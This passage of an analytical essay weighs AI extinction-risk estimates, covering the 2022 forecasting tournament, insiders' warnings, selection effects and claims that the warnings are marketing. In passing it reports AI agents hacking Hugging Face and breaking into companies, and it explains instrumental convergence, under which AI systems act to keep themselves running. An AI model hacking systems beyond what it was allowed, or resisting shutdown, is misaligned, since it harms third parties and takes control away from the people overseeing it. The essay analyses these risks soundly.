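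Hickman (2024) gave a better reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and thinks probabilities for such events can be useful to policymakers. She argues, among other things, that stated probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress well. This works for AI progress because those forecasts can be checked within a few years, but no one would be alive to check a forecast of extinction that came true.

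People who refuse to give a number are still judging how likely catastrophe is. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, puts the probability of complete extinction "so low it isn't worth discussing". Readers could take that to mean anything from 1% to one in a billion, and Lambert could keep the same words if his estimate rose tenfold. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the blunt wording of a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, though they disagree with its claim that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But that claim makes sense only if the risk isn't negligible, so it also relies on a rough probability, which readers have to guess.

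Numbers can be vague in practice too. Narayanan and Kapoor write that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a weakness in their conclusion. In the comments on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and Englander sensibly added that the policies should also work if it is high.

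### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute made the most elaborate attempt to get better estimates. In its tournament from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other threats worked in teams and wrote out their reasoning. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the institute rewarded participants partly for predicting one another's answers, and also paid for persuasive arguments.

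Narayanan and Kapoor give these results for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| Group | A quarter gave this or less | Median | A quarter gave this or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The institute had hoped that discussion would narrow the gap, but according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated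 how worried the others were. But somebody who thinks only much more powerful AI is dangerous would also make ordinary short-term forecasts and alarming long-term ones, so that pattern of forecasts doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly.

About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which many people consider AI a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts were also more likely to drop out (51% against 19%, according to a commenter on the announcement). The 3% is therefore the median of an unusual group, and may be higher or lower than the median for AI experts generally.

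Participants could also see seven earlier estimates in their reading material on AI, four of which were exactly 5%. Some participants may have been reluctant to give numbers far from those already published.

Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation, not quantitative models. Dietterich had a similar complaint about the answers in AI Impacts' surveys. But unlike most people with a well-known p(doom), the participants had spent months on the questions and left a record of their reasoning for others to examine.

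### Who predicted AI progress

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the institute reports that both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

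This favours the experts. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as green hydrogen and nuclear weapons. Participants with better short-term records didn't give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. That result is little evidence about AI in particular, since someone could do well overall by being right about hydrogen.

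Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In December 2024, AI researchers' median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd also considers "AI 2027" one of the most accurate forecasts. He links to its authors' own blog for the claim that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, a claim Timewell had been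 unable to trace.

His title is slightly too sweeping. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts in one survey were close on four of five tests and clearly too low only on the fifth, which measured cybersecurity. But the larger errors have continued. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

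Over the period Todd reviews, ignoring company leaders would have made most people's forecasts worse, even though those leaders profit from hype and so have a reason to exaggerate progress. That is a reason not to dismiss them solely because of their incentives. A reader of his earlier article *The case for AGI by 2030* had compared listening to them with asking tobacco executives whether smoking is safe.

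A good record of predicting AI progress doesn't show that someone is right about extinction. Suppose two researchers both gave a 90% chance of AGI by 2030. One thinks there is a 2% chance that it then kills everyone, and the other thinks there is a 60% chance. If neither sees any danger without AGI, their overall estimates are 1.8% and 54%. If AGI arrives by 2030, both will look like good forecasters, but they will still disagree just as much about extinction.

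Forecasting what AI can do is also different from forecasting its effects on the world. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, although they underestimated the technology. Extinction would be an effect on the world too, and its likelihood depends on what AI systems do with their abilities and how well people respond.

Progress is still relevant, since people who thought extinction unlikely only because they expected slow progress should now raise their estimates. In a survey connected with the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2070. Their doubts about progress therefore partly explain their low estimates, but they were far less worried than Hubinger even when they assumed such AI would arrive.

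### Inside knowledge and selection

Lab employees can see unreleased models, and they know how well their safety methods work. When Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, he was describing his own field at his own company, and few people could know it better. His 10% estimate, which got the headlines, also depends on what other companies and governments will do and how future systems will behave, where inside knowledge helps less. His statement about the plan is therefore stronger evidence than the estimate.

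A warning is evidence of serious danger to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to give it if the danger were slight. People who worry about AI often choose to work on safety, so many safety researchers would give warnings even if the danger were slight.

Suppose 80% of the people who joined a lab to prevent a catastrophe would put the risk above 10% if the danger were serious, and 60% would do so even if it were slight. A listener who began by thinking the danger equally likely to be serious or slight should be only 57% confident that it is serious after hearing one of them give that estimate. If the shares among the lab's chip designers were 40% and 10%, hearing the same estimate from a chip designer should raise the listener's confidence to 80%. The percentages are invented, but they show why a warning from someone who didn't join a lab to prevent a catastrophe can carry more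 weight.

Selection can also lower estimates. People who are certain that AI will end in disaster may refuse to work at a frontier lab, and those who do work there have salaries and shares that give them an incentive to believe the risk is tolerable. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only reasons why estimates might be too high. They argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for policy, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are too high.

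Lambert accepts that many insiders have forecast AI's abilities better than he did. But he says staff at OpenAI and especially Anthropic often work with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgement. He thinks they expect too much from self-improving AI, because people still have to allocate resources and the models remain weak at intuition and creativity. His evidence about the culture is mostly his own and his friends' impressions, which are a reason for caution but don't measure how much judgement is distorted.

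### Familiarity with safety research

If insiders worry more because they know more, then outsiders who learn the same arguments should worry more too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. The respondents, two-thirds of them academics, rated their familiarity with several ideas from safety research and their agreement with statements about AI.

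One idea was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will use some of the same means to reach them, such as keeping themselves running. People more familiar with it were less likely to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs" (a correlation of −0.30) or that catastrophic risks are overstated (−0.23). Field concludes that unfamiliarity is "strongly correlated" with lower concern, but these correlations are weak. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in answers that familiarity accounts for, about 9% for the first statement and 5% for the second. Familiarity had almost no correlation with whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which 77% did.

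It is also unclear whether reading about safety makes people worried or worried people are more likely to read about safety. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample, most of them from a single fellowship programme, were familiar with the ideas and much more concerned than the other participants. Field also had participants read a short passage, either a warning about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and found no clear effect on their views. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments.

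Field's abstract also misstates one of the survey's results. It says only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 37% or more knew at least a little about it. Repeating the abstract makes the experts look less familiar with safety research than they were.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Shendruk thinks it's a "safe bet" that somebody benefits when insiders warn of extinction. Such warnings make a company's product sound enormously powerful and distract from harms that AI already causes, such as scams. They may also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. A commenter on Newport's essay made that last argument, and another replied that the cost of training frontier models already keeps most rivals out.

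Newport argues that companies could stop developing the most dangerous kind of AI agent, which runs for days without supervision and has hacking tools, and lose almost none of their projected revenue. He guesses that they continue because they believe superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it. He hears a threat in the warnings because the speakers say they may be building a weapon of mass destruction, yet their companies carry on. If he is right, the staff mean what they say, but their fear comes from an ideology and so is weak evidence of the actual danger.

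The staff's assurances, such as Hubinger's "earnestly" and Drake Thomas's offer to burn his equity, can't show whether they are sincere, because a good marketer would write such things too.

A warning that hurts the speaker's own interests is better evidence. Coxon gave up his job. Hubinger kept his, but he told the public that his employer, which was preparing to sell shares, didn't know how to make its most ambitious product safe. Kokotajlo's estimate didn't fall after he left OpenAI and no longer had its products to promote. Investigators could learn more from whether executives sound as worried in internal messages as they do in public, and whether companies give up revenue because of the risk. Lambert thinks OpenAI probably delayed its latest models after some of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but he doubts such caution will last under financial pressure.

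People who believe that everyone may die have an obvious reason to want an audience, so planning for publicity isn't proof of bad faith. Lambert says that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and suspects that Coxon also asked campaigners to spread the news. Lambert still considers him sincere and sees no plot to win favourable regulation.

The size of that audience doesn't show how large the risk is either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's thread, which passed 100 million views within days, with a similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024, which got 6.1 million. He suggests that anger about data centres had made the public more receptive. He also describes "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. This can happen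 whether or not the claim is true.

### Extinction and lesser disasters

Lambert wants people to discuss extinction separately from smaller disasters, such as AI-assisted attacks on power grids or the misuse of biology. He praises Hubinger for at least writing plainly about killing "all humans", because many people use "existential risk" to mean quite different things. He fears that the public will come to see extinction as the whole case for AI safety, and that those who find it absurd will dismiss the other dangers too.

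The separation also makes insiders' estimates easier to check. AI agents have already broken into real companies, so a forecaster can start from recorded incidents. A prediction about next year's attacks will also soon prove right or wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, as long as forecasters define the outcome clearly.

But Lambert has no better reference class for his very low estimate of extinction than Hubinger has for his high one. Lambert also acknowledges an interest in the debate. He supports open models, which anyone can download and run, and expects governments to restrict them severely if someone uses one for a serious attack. A commenter on his essay argued that the Hugging Face hack had already shown a substantial risk of losing control, even without self-improving AI. If so, the two kinds of danger are less distinct than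 Lambert suggests, because a failure that causes a limited disaster today could do far more harm with a more capable system.
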